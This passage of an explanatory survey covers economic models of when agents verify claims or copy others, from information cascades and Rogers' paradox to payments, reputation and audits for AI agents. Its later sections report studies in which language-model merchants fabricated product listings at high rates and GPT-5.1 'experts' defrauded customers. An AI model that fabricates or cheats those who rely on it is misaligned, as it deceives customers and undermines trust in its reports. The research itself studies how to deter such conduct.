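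The loss is greater if each agent sees only the agent just before it and errors occur independently. Accuracy then falls with each agent, from 70% for the first to 68%, 66% and 65% for the next three. The eighth agent would be right less than 60% of the time by copying, so it verifies instead, and the cycle starts again. One agent in seven verifies, and average accuracy is about 65%.

Errors in copying also change how an observer should treat dissent. In a cascade with free signals and no errors, agents that follow the crowd have usually seen more choices than those that departed from it earlier, so they are better informed on average. When agents misread a shared report, the first agent may end up disagreeing with all the others. It is then right 70% of the time and the others 30%, because it looked at evidence while they copied a mistake.

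### Charging agents to look

A charge for seeing what others chose can make a population more accurate. Suppose private signals are free again, but an agent must pay 0.15 to see all earlier choices. Its own signal makes it right 70% of the time, so it pays only if seeing those choices would raise its probability of being right by more than 0.15. The seventh agent is the first to pay, because combining six independent choices with its own signal makes it right 87% of the time. The charge leads the first six agents to choose independently, so no one has to enforce a rule against looking at earlier choices.

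If agents follow their own signals when the evidence is tied, those late in the sequence are right about 90% of the time when looking costs 0.15, compared with 84% when it is free. The charge exceeds the 0.06 improvement, so they are worse off overall unless someone refunds it. A charge above 0.3 would stop everyone from looking, since even certainty would not be worth that much, and accuracy would fall to 70%.

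A very small charge for looking at earlier agents' choices can leave agents better off, even after paying it. When looking is free and agents settle ties by tossing a coin, cascades are right 75% of the time. With any charge, the second agent does not look, because seeing a single earlier choice cannot improve its own. Its choice then reveals its signal, and late agents are right about 81% of the time.

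Kultti and Miettinen studied a model with two possible signals and a cost for each choice observed. *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (Song, 2018) confirms that such costs can raise welfare for a wider range of signals. In Song's model, each agent sees its own signal, decides whether to pay, and chooses which earlier agents to observe. An agent that is 95% sure will not pay 0.06 to look, because it could gain at most 0.05. Agents with strong signals therefore choose independently, and later agents can learn from their choices.

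These independent agents are sometimes wrong, so observing a few of them is not enough. Song proves that when observing others has a cost and some signals are strong enough that observing isn't worthwhile, late observers can learn the truth only if the number of choices they observe grows without limit. When observing is free and signals can be arbitrarily strong, agents can learn the truth by following one recent predecessor.

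The laboratory experiment in *Social Learning through Endogenous Information Acquisition* supports the prediction that a small charge for observing others improves decisions. But its subjects tended to conform, and they often predicted less well when they paid to observe others. Nei (2019), in *Herding with Costs to Observation*, finds that such charges can raise or lower the chance of a correct herd.

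The argument for a charge also assumes that agents already have their own evidence. Ghosh (2021), in *Too Costly To Follow Blindly*, studies agents that must pay for private evidence as well, and finds that only making this evidence cheaper is sure to raise welfare. When private evidence becomes more expensive, agents' choices reveal less, so others can learn less by watching them.

### Unequal costs, hidden choices and eager verifiers

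The volunteer's dilemma derived above gives every agent the same cost. If costs differ and everyone knows them, agents with higher costs verify more often in the mixed equilibrium, which makes it hard to believe as a prediction. Suppose two agents each lose 10 if neither verifies, and verifying costs one of them 1 and the other 2. For both to be indifferent between verifying and abstaining, the agent with the lower cost must abstain 20% of the time and the agent with the higher cost only 10%.

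The oddity disappears if agents know only their own costs. Each agent verifies if its cost is below some cutoff. If a hundred agents have costs spread evenly between 0 and 2, and *L* is 10, the cutoff is about 0.09. Between four and five agents verify on average, and the chance that nobody does is about 0.9%, compared with almost 10% when every agent has the average cost of 1. As the group grows, the chance that nobody verifies approaches the lowest possible cost divided by *L*. It therefore approaches zero only if costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, the same condition that Mueller-Frank and Pai found for agents in sequence.

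That condition may not hold if agents cannot see all earlier choices. *Collective Search in Networks* (Lomys, 2023) extends Mueller-Frank and Pai's model to agents that see only some of their predecessors. Even with search costs arbitrarily close to zero, learning fails if agents connect, directly or through others, to only finitely many agents. If search costs cannot fall below some positive level, late agents can still do as well as a lone searcher with the lowest possible cost, provided that isolated agents keep arriving, even as a shrinking share of the total, and enough other agents can see the isolated agents' choices. When choices are hidden, agents may also incur search costs to retry an option that others have already rejected.

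Agents that decide in sequence may also be able to wait and see what others do, as in a model by Zhang that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe. Agents with more accurate signals have less to gain from waiting, so the best-informed agent eventually acts first and all the others copy it at once. The population has then also lost time, and its choice still rests on one agent's signal.

People do not always behave as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* notes that experiments typically fail to find the predicted rise in the chance that nobody volunteers. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of 3 to about 100 people who played only once. The rate of volunteering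 did not fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups.

One explanation is that some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 or $4 to help the member who got nothing, and only the first to volunteer would pay. People who only wanted someone to help had no reason to hurry, yet between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible instant. The share was lowest when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and highest when it cost $1 and the helper was publicly recognized.

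If 15% of agents always verify, a group of thirty has less than a 1% chance of containing none. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people are common enough to overcome free-riding unless a task needs widespread participation. But their subjects were helping a person in the same room, and people may be less eager to check a stranger's data.

Language models may also contribute when they gain nothing by it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested them in a game in which a group suffers a loss unless its members contribute enough. When the models played with scripted partners that made every contribution a waste, no model adopted the best response of contributing nothing. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

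## A changing world and a stable share of verifiers

When a claim is permanently true or false, one good check can serve every later agent, so few agents have reason to repeat it. If the right answer can change, old findings lose their value and verification stays worthwhile. For example, a database entry on the best way to prompt a model may be correct when an agent tests it and wrong after the model's next update. The longer other agents keep citing the entry, the more one of them would gain by retesting it.

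In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) modelled this with an imaginary species, the "snerdwump". Some snerdwumps put effort into finding out for themselves which behaviour suits the current environment. Others copy a member of the previous generation, which takes little effort but may leave them with behaviour that no longer works. Rogers used the model to test the common belief that if the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, culture must on average make its bearers better off.

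### The equilibrium share

In a simple form of the model, the right answer changes with probability *u* in each period. Verifiers always find the current answer, at a cost *c*. A right answer is worth *b* and a wrong one nothing. Each deferrer copies a random member of the previous generation, so it is right only if that agent was right and the answer has not changed since. The ratio *k* = *c*/*b* is the cost of verifying relative to the value of being right.

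A verifier's payoff is *b* − *c*, whatever the others do. A deferrer's payoff is *b* times its chance of being right. Whichever type does better becomes more common, so the population settles where the two payoffs are equal. Dividing both by *b* gives

deferrers' accuracy = 1 − *k*.

The share of verifiers, *x*, follows from this. If *a* is the average accuracy of the whole population, a deferrer is right with probability (1 − *u*)*a*, so *a* must equal (1 − *k*)/(1 − *u*). But *a* is also the average over verifiers, who are always right, and deferrers, who are right with probability 1 − *k*. That makes it *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *k*). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *x* gives

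*x* = [*u*/(1 − *u*)] × [(1 − *k*)/*k*].

The formula holds when *k* is greater than *u*. Otherwise everyone verifies, because even a copy of last period's right answer is too likely to be out of date.

With *u* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.25, one third of agents verify. Deferrers are right 75% of the time, and average accuracy is 83%. Both types have an average payoff of 0.75*b*, the same as if everyone verified, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

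The two types do equally well only over the long run. In the period when the answer changes, every deferrer is wrong. In the next four periods, 33%, 56%, 70% and 80% of deferrers are right, as the new answer spreads from the verifiers. Verifiers do better in the period of the change and the three after it. After that, deferrers do better until the next change. *Model 18*, a tutorial that simulates Rogers' model, shows the same alternation. In its simulation, verifiers find the right answer only half the time, and at equilibrium five agents in six defer. The population is right only a third of the time, although any deferrer could raise its accuracy to one half by verifying.

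### Too few verifiers

For any share *x*, average accuracy is *x*/(*u* + *x*(1 − *u*)), and the average payoff is *b* times this, minus *cx*. The payoff is highest when

*x* = (√(*u*/*k*) − *u*)/(1 − *u*).

In the example this is about 60%, which would give an average accuracy of almost 94% and an average payoff of about 0.79*b*. But deferrers would then be right 84% of the time, so any verifier could raise its payoff from 0.75*b* to 0.84*b* by switching to deferring. Agents keep switching until the share of verifiers falls to its equilibrium of a third. The difference between the two shares is the effect of the information externality.

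The equilibrium responds differently to the rate of change and to the cost of verifying:

| Chance of change (*u*) | Relative cost (*k*) | Share of verifiers | Deferrers' accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 3% | 75% | 76% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 11% | 50% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.125 | 78% | 87.5% | 97% |

When the world changes faster, the share of verifiers rises but deferrers' accuracy does not, because the extra verifiers only make up for the faster loss of old information. Average accuracy still rises because more agents are verifying. When verification takes less effort, both the share of verifiers and the accuracy of what deferrers copy rise.

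Slower change doesn't help deferrers either. At a 1% chance of change, they are still right only 75% of the time, because hardly anyone verifies. If the answer never changes, the paradox disappears, and the simulations in *Model 18* end with almost everyone copying and an average payoff clearly above that of verifiers.

Rogers' version has only two possible states of the environment, and a disturbance leaves either equally likely, so outdated behaviour is right half the time by luck. If *k* is the cost of verifying relative to the gain over guessing, the formula for the share of verifiers is the same, but deferrers' accuracy is 1 − *k*/2, or 87.5% in the example. Rogers also calculated that for 90% of snerdwumps to copy and still behave appropriately, with a correlation of 0.9 between behaviour and environment, changes in the environment must be 162 generations apart on average, or nearly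 4,700 years for humans.

Rogers concluded that something missing from the model must explain why human culture is useful. The model's copiers choose whom to copy at random, without favouring behaviour that works. They never improve on what they copy, and they don't choose how to learn based on the quality of the available information. Most replies to the paradox relax one of these assumptions.

### Copying first and verifying when it fails

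*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) lets each agent both defer and verify. A critical learner copies first and verifies only if the copied answer turns out to be wrong. If everyone in the paper's example does this, everyone ends up right, and a copied answer fails only when the truth has just changed. Agents then verify in 10% of decisions and average a payoff of 0.975*b*, compared with 0.79*b* for the best mixture of verifiers and plain deferrers.

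The paradox arises because each new deferrer makes deferring less accurate. Critical learners don't have this effect, since they correct what they copy before others copy them. Enquist and colleagues find that a population of critical learners is stable unless copying is very unreliable, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than verifying. How often verifying succeeds makes little difference. At the settings in *Model 18*, where verifying succeeds only half the time, a population of critical learners would be right 91% of the time and verify in 18% of decisions.

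This solution depends on agents noticing, without extra effort, that a copied answer is wrong. An animal that falls ill after a meal can do that, and so can a programmer whose copied code crashes, but an agent that cites a false result from a database may not notice the error. In the example, critical learners do better than a population of verifiers only if they notice more than a quarter of their wrong answers.

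Suppose instead that agents can always recognise a wrong answer, but that testing each copied answer reduces their payoff by 0.1*b*, less than half the reduction from finding the right one. Some agents will then free-ride again, skipping the test and relying on others to have done it. At equilibrium, about 72% test what they copy and the rest copy blindly. The average payoff is 0.87*b*, still well above 0.75*b*. The gain depends on how much less work it takes to test an answer than to find one. If the only test is to rerun the whole analysis, copying first saves no work.

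Agents can also verify first and copy only if they fail to find an answer. At the settings in *Model 18*, these "conditional" learners would be as accurate as critical learners but would have to do the work of verifying every time. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) notes that Enquist and colleagues found critical learners clearly superior, while later work found many conditions that favour conditional learners.

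Ehn and Laland then let agents refine an answer step by step, as people refined the axe from a plain rock to a sharpened head on a handle. Each refinement adds value but makes the answer harder to copy. Rogers' paradox returns for plain copiers. If every refinement adds the same value, critical learners are no longer stable either, because no answer is ever good enough to stop refining. Conditional learners still resolve the paradox.

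### Neighbours, specialists and a tournament

Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, placed 6,400 simulated agents on a grid, where they could copy either anyone or only their eight neighbours. Spatial structure sometimes allowed plain copying to raise average fitness, in which case Rogers' paradox did not hold. In other conditions, copying spread even though it left the population worse off than if everyone had verified. A likely reason is that copiers next to verifiers get fresh information and multiply, while copiers deep inside a cluster pass stale information to each other. Critical and conditional learners could overcome both problems, but in some conditions plain copiers outcompeted them.

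Specialisation can also resolve the paradox. In *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, agents with limited cognitive resources face a more complex environment, and those that combine copying with specialised learning raise the population's fitness. To see why, suppose the example above has two kinds of claim, and each agent can verify one kind for 0.05*b* and the other for 0.25*b*, with half the population specialising in each. Every agent verifies the claims in its own field and copies the rest, on which it is right 82% of the time. Its average payoff per claim is 0.88*b*, compared with 0.85*b* if it verified everything. The paradox requires verifiers to be indifferent between verifying and copying, but specialists do better by verifying claims in their own field.

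In 2010, Rendell and colleagues published the results of a computer tournament with 104 entries. Each strategy determined when simulated agents tried something new, observed others or used what they already knew, in an environment where the best behaviour changed over time. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did very well, even when copying took no less effort than trial and error. The winner learned almost entirely by copying and gave older information less weight. Copying worked because agents mostly performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw a selection of what worked rather than a random sample. But a tournament rewards strategies that spread, and a strategy can spread without making the population better off, as Rogers' copiers did.

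### Rational agents who see one or two predecessors

Deferrers in Rogers' model copy without thinking about where the answer came from. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) studied agents who reason correctly about how often the answer changes and how others behave. One of two options is right in each period, and the right one switches with probability *λ*. Each agent sees what a few randomly chosen predecessors did, decides whether to buy a private signal at cost *c*, and then chooses an option. A right choice is worth 1.

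Suppose a signal is right 70% of the time and costs 0.1. An agent that sees nobody buys it and expects a payoff of 0.6. Suppose now that every agent sees one predecessor. If copying were right more than 60% of the time, nobody would buy a signal, and copied choices would soon carry no information. So if the answer changes slowly enough, copying must be right exactly 60% of the time, and agents randomise between buying and copying. With *λ* at 5%, each agent buys with probability of about 11%. Agents are then right 61% of the time, compared with 70% in isolation, but their average payoff is still 0.6 because they buy fewer signals. If the signal is perfect, this equilibrium is the one in Rogers' two-state model.

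With two predecessors, an agent that sees them disagree learns nothing from them and always buys a signal. If agents always copied when their predecessors agreed, that could not be an equilibrium, even if the answer rarely changed. To see why, suppose that all agents with unanimous samples copy, and that only a few agents still choose option A. Each of those few appears in about two samples, nearly always next to someone who chose B. An agent with such a sample buys a signal and chooses A with probability 70% if A is right and 30% if it is wrong. The number choosing A is therefore multiplied by 1.4 in a period when A is right and by 0.6 in a period when it is wrong. One period of each leaves 84% of the original number.

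Over time A dies out, and the population sticks to B whether or not B is right. Unanimous samples are then uninformative, so agents who see them would want to verify. In equilibrium, agents who see agreement must therefore verify with positive probability. When the answer changes slowly, they randomise, verifying often enough to keep the population from getting stuck but not so often that copying becomes clearly better.

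When signals can take only two values, agents earn the same average payoff whether they see no predecessors, one or two. With more varied signals, agents who see one or two predecessors earn more on average than agents who see none. But when the world changes slowly enough, seeing two is worse than seeing one. Agents whose two predecessors agree do no better than agents who see only one, because they must remain willing to verify, and agents whose predecessors disagree do worse.

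In almost every period, most agents make the same choice. When the correct answer changes, they keep making the old choice for a while and then switch quickly to the new one. In the example where each agent sees two predecessors, the common choice is wrong about 40% of the time, even if changes are extremely rare. Lévy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Banerjee and Fudenberg, in which the answer never changes and seeing two predecessors is enough for the population to learn the truth.

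Agents can do better with larger samples. If they see three predecessors, signals are right at most two thirds of the time, and the population turns over gradually, there is an equilibrium in which agents earn more on average than they would in isolation. Agents copy when the predecessors they see agree, and sometimes verify when those predecessors disagree. Weak signals help here because, unlike perfect signals, they keep a few agents choosing the unpopular option, and these dissenters help the population notice a change.

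Lévy and colleagues also show that the failure comes from incentives. A planner could order agents to verify with a small probability when their sample agrees, more often as it becomes more divided, and always when it is evenly split. If changes were rare, almost all agents would be right and very few would verify. But copying would then be so reliable that no agent who saw agreement would choose to verify.

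### An AI system that learns from those who copy it

People can now copy from AI systems that have learned from what people wrote. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds such a system to a simulation of a thousand agents. The right behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Agents can learn for themselves, which carries a penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time once that penalty is included. They can also copy a random agent or the AI system without a penalty. After each step, the system's accuracy is set to the population's average.

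Average fitness stayed at about 0.58, the same as when agents could only learn for themselves. It did not rise when Collins and colleagues gave the AI system a relative advantage by increasing the fitness penalty for copying other people or making such copying less reliable. Rogers's explanation applies here. More agents copy the system until doing so is no better than learning for themselves, and the system has no evidence of its own to add. The result would not apply to an AI agent that can run experiments, because such an agent is also a verifier.

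Collins and colleagues then consider a less favourable case, in which learning from the AI system affects people's own ability to learn about the world. In Rogers' model, a long period of copying does not make someone worse at verifying.

### When good advice discourages learning

AI advice can also make people worse off even when it is correct. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, is useful in only one case and has no value without general knowledge.

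When people make an effort to learn, they gain knowledge specific to their own case and add a little to the general knowledge their community shares. Each person's addition is too small to affect their own payoff, so they learn only to help with their own case. AI gives them accurate advice about that case but, in the basic model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

General knowledge goes out of date because the facts it describes drift at random. If *X* is its precision, *E* is the precision that everyone's efforts add in a period, and *σ*² is the variance of the drift, precision in the next period is given by

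1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *σ*².

Better AI advice reduces the benefit of learning for oneself, so people make less effort and *E* falls. In Rogers' model, verifiers persist because verifying becomes more attractive than copying when shared information gets worse. That correction is missing here. Worse general knowledge also makes specific knowledge less valuable, which gives people even less reason to learn.

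Whether general knowledge can disappear depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. When *X* is small, keeping it constant takes effort roughly in proportion to *X*², so a tenth of the knowledge needs about a hundredth of the effort. The reward for effort shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of *X*. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, people do more than enough to maintain a small stock of knowledge, but if effort falls by more than 4%, a small stock shrinks to nothing.

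In the first case, more accurate AI advice lowers general knowledge in the long run but does not wipe it out. In the second, the outcome depends on how much general knowledge the community starts with, and more accurate advice raises the amount it needs to avoid collapse. If the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever the starting amount. The threshold of four is high, since with the quadratic costs that economists often assume, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by only about 1%. The analysis is purely theoretical, so it does not show which fields, if any, are in the second case.

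AI advice can do harm without causing collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how much people initially know about their own situation, long-run welfare falls once advice passes some finite level of accuracy, whichever case applies, because the loss of general knowledge then outweighs the benefit of better advice. Improving the way people pool general knowledge always raises welfare. If AI advice is too accurate, the best policy of the kind they study is to withhold it until general knowledge has recovered, and then add noise to keep its accuracy at the best level.

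These conclusions weaken if AI can produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI system that adds a fixed amount of new evidence each period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. They expect this to matter most where a machine can check the results, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs. In these fields AI does some of the verifying, so the accuracy of shared knowledge no longer depends only on people's willingness to learn.

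## Models of payment, reputation and audit for verification

Agents left to themselves verify too little because each ignores the value of its findings to others. To increase verification, a designer can isolate early agents, charge agents to see others' choices or require independent search. Payments, reputation and audits instead change what an agent gains by verifying or loses by not verifying.

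### Paying for a check

An agent verifies if the payment, plus its own benefit from the result, covers the cost. In the database example, a rerun uses 1 unit and saves an agent 2 units if no other agent does one. Suppose all hundred agents contribute equally to a fund that pays *r* units for each rerun. If *h* is the chance that none of the others reruns the analysis, agents randomise when

2*h* + *r* = 1.

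A larger payment therefore lowers *h*, with these results:

| Payment per rerun | Expected reruns | Accuracy | Average loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 units | 1.4 | 95% | 0.51 |
| 0.9 units | 3.0 | 99% | 0.13 |
| More than 1 unit | 100 | 100% | 1.00 |

The losses include contributions to the fund. A payment of 0.5 units almost halves the average loss, although the fund pays out only about 0.7 units in total. A payment above 1 unit cancels the benefit, because every agent then reruns the analysis and ninety-nine of the reruns add nothing. The best arrangement would be to pay one named agent slightly more than 1 unit and the others nothing, which would cut the average loss to about 0.01.

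All this requires the fund to tell a real rerun from a false report of one. Otherwise an agent could take the payment and skip the work.

### Keeping customers

An agent may verify its answers even when nobody can observe its effort, if customers notice its errors and leave. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market in which AI agents buy answers from upstream models and resell them. Before each sale, an agent can put effort into verifying the answer. A customer who receives a false answer never comes back.

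Let *h*₀ be the error rate without verification and *h* the rate with it. An agent makes an effort that costs *c* only if

*c* ≤ *δ*(*h*₀ − *h*)*V*,

where *V* is the value of keeping the customer and *δ* is the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is what the agent saves by skipping verification, and the right side is the future profit it can expect to lose. If *δ* is zero, no agent verifies.

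An agent gains from keeping a customer only if it profits from each sale, so the price must exceed its costs. Competition pushes the price down to the lowest level that still sustains the agent's effort. In the paper's numerical example, an upstream answer costs 0.05 and is wrong 20% of the time, and *δ* is 0.95. Effort costing 0.125 halves the error rate. To sustain that effort, the price must be about 0.36, of which 0.19 is profit. If *δ* is 0.75, the profit must be about 0.54.

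Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that effort increases with the share of customers who care most about accuracy. These customers gain more from a correct answer and lose more from a false one. When *δ* is high, the gain from correct answers matters more, because a customer who leaves after one false answer gives up all the later correct ones.

The proof holds the upstream model fixed. In the example, once about a quarter of customers are demanding, agents switch to a more expensive upstream model that makes fewer errors. Accuracy then comes partly from the better model and partly from the agents' own checks.

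Customers also have to notice errors. If they noticed only one in ten, the same effort would require a profit of about 0.78 per answer. The price would then exceed the answer's value to the less demanding customers, so the market could not support that level of verification for everyone.

Iyidogan and Ozkes did not run any language models. Two experiments with language models suggest that reputation may affect them less than it would affect the agents in the theory, though these experiments measured fraud and fabrication, not effort spent on verifying. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play experts and customers in markets where only the expert knew which treatment a customer needed. Over 16 rounds, letting customers recognise experts they had used before had small and inconsistent effects on fraud. One theoretical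 explanation is that an expert has no future business to protect in a known final round, and if everyone foresees this, the incentive to be honest disappears from earlier rounds too. But the customers also tended to look only at prices and not at what an expert could gain by cheating.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested AI merchants that wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% even though they were told to be honest. The researchers then designed a penalty that a platform can use when it receives complaints but can't tell whether the listings are true. The penalty lowers a merchant's reputation only when complaints exceed the number that customers' honest mistakes would explain.

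Merchants fabricated less when fabrication reduced their sales, but this depended on an extra prompt to reconsider their behavior whenever their score fell. Stating the reputation rule alone did not lead them to correct themselves in this way. A language model may therefore need help connecting lost sales to its own behavior before the incentive has much effect.

### Auditing

An auditor can look for skipped work directly. Suppose verifying costs an agent *c*, and an auditor examines a fraction *a* of decisions and imposes a penalty *F* whenever it finds that the agent did not verify. An agent that skips verification saves *c* and expects to lose *aF*, so verifying pays when

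*aF* > *c*.

If verifying costs an agent 1 unit and the auditor examines 5% of decisions, the penalty for skipping verification must exceed 20 units to make verifying worthwhile. If the auditor examines 20%, a penalty above 5 units is enough. Any benefit the agent gets from the check itself reduces the penalty needed.

The penalty must be larger when the auditor can see only whether a claim was false, not whether the agent checked it, because an agent that skips verification then escapes the penalty whenever the claim is true. With 20% of claims false and 5% of decisions audited, the penalty must exceed 100 units, or 1,000 if only 2% of claims are false. Mistaken penalties also weaken the incentive to verify, because verifying no longer guarantees that an agent avoids the penalty. If the auditor can see skipped checks but also penalises a fifth of the audited agents that did verify, the minimum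 penalty rises from 20 units to 25.

Auditing all hundred agents in the database example would make them all rerun the analysis, which is as wasteful as paying them all. Appointing one agent to rerun it and auditing only that agent would be better. If an audit is itself a rerun and happens 5% of the time, the group does 1.05 reruns on average instead of 100 or more.

The auditor needs a reason to audit as well. Suppose an audit costs it 1 unit and catching an agent that skipped verification is worth 10 units. If fewer than 10% of agents skip, an audit costs more than it returns on average. But if the auditor stops, more agents skip. The only equilibrium has 10% of agents skipping, however large the penalty. A larger penalty only reduces the number of audits needed to hold the share at 10%. To get the share below 10%, the auditor has to commit to audits that will usually find nothing.

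*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies audits to the claims that AI agents make to each other. One agent proposes an action and sends a short explanation along with structured claims that a program can check, such as "risk is within the limit". The receiving agent audits some proposals and rejects those that fail. In ambiguous cases, it also rejects proposals without checkable claims.

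A dishonest proposer gains *V* if the receiver accepts a bad proposal and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. If *d* is the probability of detection, and honest and dishonest reports cost the same to write, misreporting does not pay when

*d*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*.

This is the basic audit rule with *V* + *L* as the penalty, since a proposer that gets caught also forfeits the gain.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the protocol with GPT-4.1 as a trader proposing deals and a risk manager deciding whether to approve them. In borderline cases that were within the rules, the risk manager approved over 96% of proposals with structured claims and at most about 9% of those without. Bad proposals made up about 1% of approvals or less in every setting with reported figures. Checking one randomly chosen claim per audit worked about as well as checking all four.

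These results are stronger evidence for structured claims than for audits. The protocol's own rules ensured that most borderline proposals without such claims would fail. Bad approvals stayed below 1% even without any audits, and the two agents' combined payoff fell slightly, from 1.64 to 1.54, as the audit rate rose from zero to 100%.

Deterrence cannot explain the low rate of bad approvals either. Audits covered 30% of proposals, so *d* was at most 0.3. The left side of the condition was at most 0.9 when *V* was 1 and *L* was 2, which is too low to deter misreporting. The shortfall was larger when *V* was 2 and *L* was 1. A trader that cared only about its payoff should have misreported in both cases, yet bad proposals made up only 0.2% and 0.4% of approvals. GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to misreport, or the requirement for checkable claims may have filtered out most bad proposals.

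### When better AI leads to worse work

Agents may also verify less because the source they rely on has improved. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and accept the output, or delegate it and check the output. If the check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task. Checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *φ* × *G* > cost of checking,

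where *p* is the AI system's accuracy, *φ* is the chance that a check finds an error and *G* is what the worker gains by redoing the task. As the AI system improves, there are fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them.

In the paper's example, work done by hand succeeds 75% of the time. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker, and 26 more to the employer. One worker would spend 1 unit of effort doing the task by hand and cannot spot the AI system's errors. If the system is right 65% of the time, delegating saves this worker 1 unit but loses 1.4 through extra failures, so the worker does the task by hand. If the system's accuracy rises to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 and the worker delegates. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

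The employer is worse off than without AI when the system's accuracy is between about 68% and 74%. In that range the system is accurate enough for the worker to rely on, but not for the employer, who has more at stake and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort. When the system is right 70% of the time, a worker who could catch every error would raise the success rate to 92.5%, and such a check would be worth 2.85 units to the worker. At 95% accuracy, it would be worth less than 0.5.

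Huang and colleagues prove that workers divide into three groups, according to how well they detect errors and how much effort the task takes them. Some do the task themselves, some delegate and verify, and the rest delegate without verifying. Because each worker's payoff is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, a small change in the AI system can switch a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything. The switch becomes gradual if delegating also reduces the payoff by an amount that rises faster than the share delegated.

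They also calculate the effect of several remedies. If the employer can observe and reward checks, more workers verify and fewer do worse work than they did without AI. A larger bonus for success improves the results of some workers but not others.

Huang and colleagues use records from a study of clinicians reading chest X-rays to show how real data could supply the model's parameters, but they do not test the model. One clinician's readings fully matched the experts' in 44.7% of cases without AI assistance and 39.5% with it, though the assistance cut the time per case by about a third. There were only 38 cases, so the difference in accuracy is two cases.

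### Choosing which claims to check

A group that can check only a few verdicts has to choose which ones. Checking those with the closest votes first seems sensible, since agreement usually suggests that a verdict is right. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) compares this rule with checking the same number of verdicts at random. The results are exact calculations on artificial votes and involve no language models.

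Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question, and the majority decides. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, all the workers rely on the same flawed evidence, which raises each one's error rate to 80% or 90%. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict with its own. The close-vote rule checks every vote that splits 5–4 or 6–3, which is about a quarter of cases. The final verdicts are wrong at these rates:

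| Rule for choosing checks | Flawed evidence misleads 80% of workers | Flawed evidence misleads 90% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Largest expected gain | 7.93% | 6.73% |

Close votes are the best ones to check when flawed evidence misleads 80% of workers, but they are worse than a random selection when it misleads 90%. At 90%, all nine workers agree on the wrong answer in 39% of the affected cases, compared with 13% at 80%. The chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong rises from 10% to 24%, so unanimous votes become the most valuable ones to check. Lévy and colleagues similarly concluded that, in a changing world, some agents must verify even when their predecessors agree.

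In the second case, a group following the rule based on expected gain checks unanimous votes first. To use this rule, the group must know how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at each margin. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest estimating these rates from a sample of cases with known answers.

The verifier also has to be independent of the flawed evidence. If that evidence misleads 80% of workers and always misleads the verifier, checking every verdict gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. The best close-vote rule that Krishnamaneni and Kurni tested for this case checks only 5–4 splits and lowers the rate to 10.39%.

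### A planner that controls the evidence

A planner can supply agents with better evidence instead of giving them a reason to verify. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) adds such a planner to the standard cascade model. Before each agent chooses, the planner sets the accuracy of that agent's private signal, and greater accuracy costs more. Agents see earlier choices and know how accurate each signal was. The planner knows no more than they do about which option is right, and it cannot lie about the signals.

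If a perfect signal costs 0.1 and a wrong choice costs 1, a planner that considers only the current agent buys the signal unless the public is already more than 90% sure of one option. Agents that paid for their own signals would do the same. Arghal and colleagues prove that a planner which also counts the benefit to later agents keeps investing beyond that point, and so corrects for the information externality.

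When a perfect signal is no longer worth its cost, this planner may buy one just accurate enough to affect the agent's choice. If the public is 92% sure, for example, the signal must be right 92% of the time. A weaker signal would start an information cascade. Once the public is sure enough, the planner stops investing and lets a cascade form.

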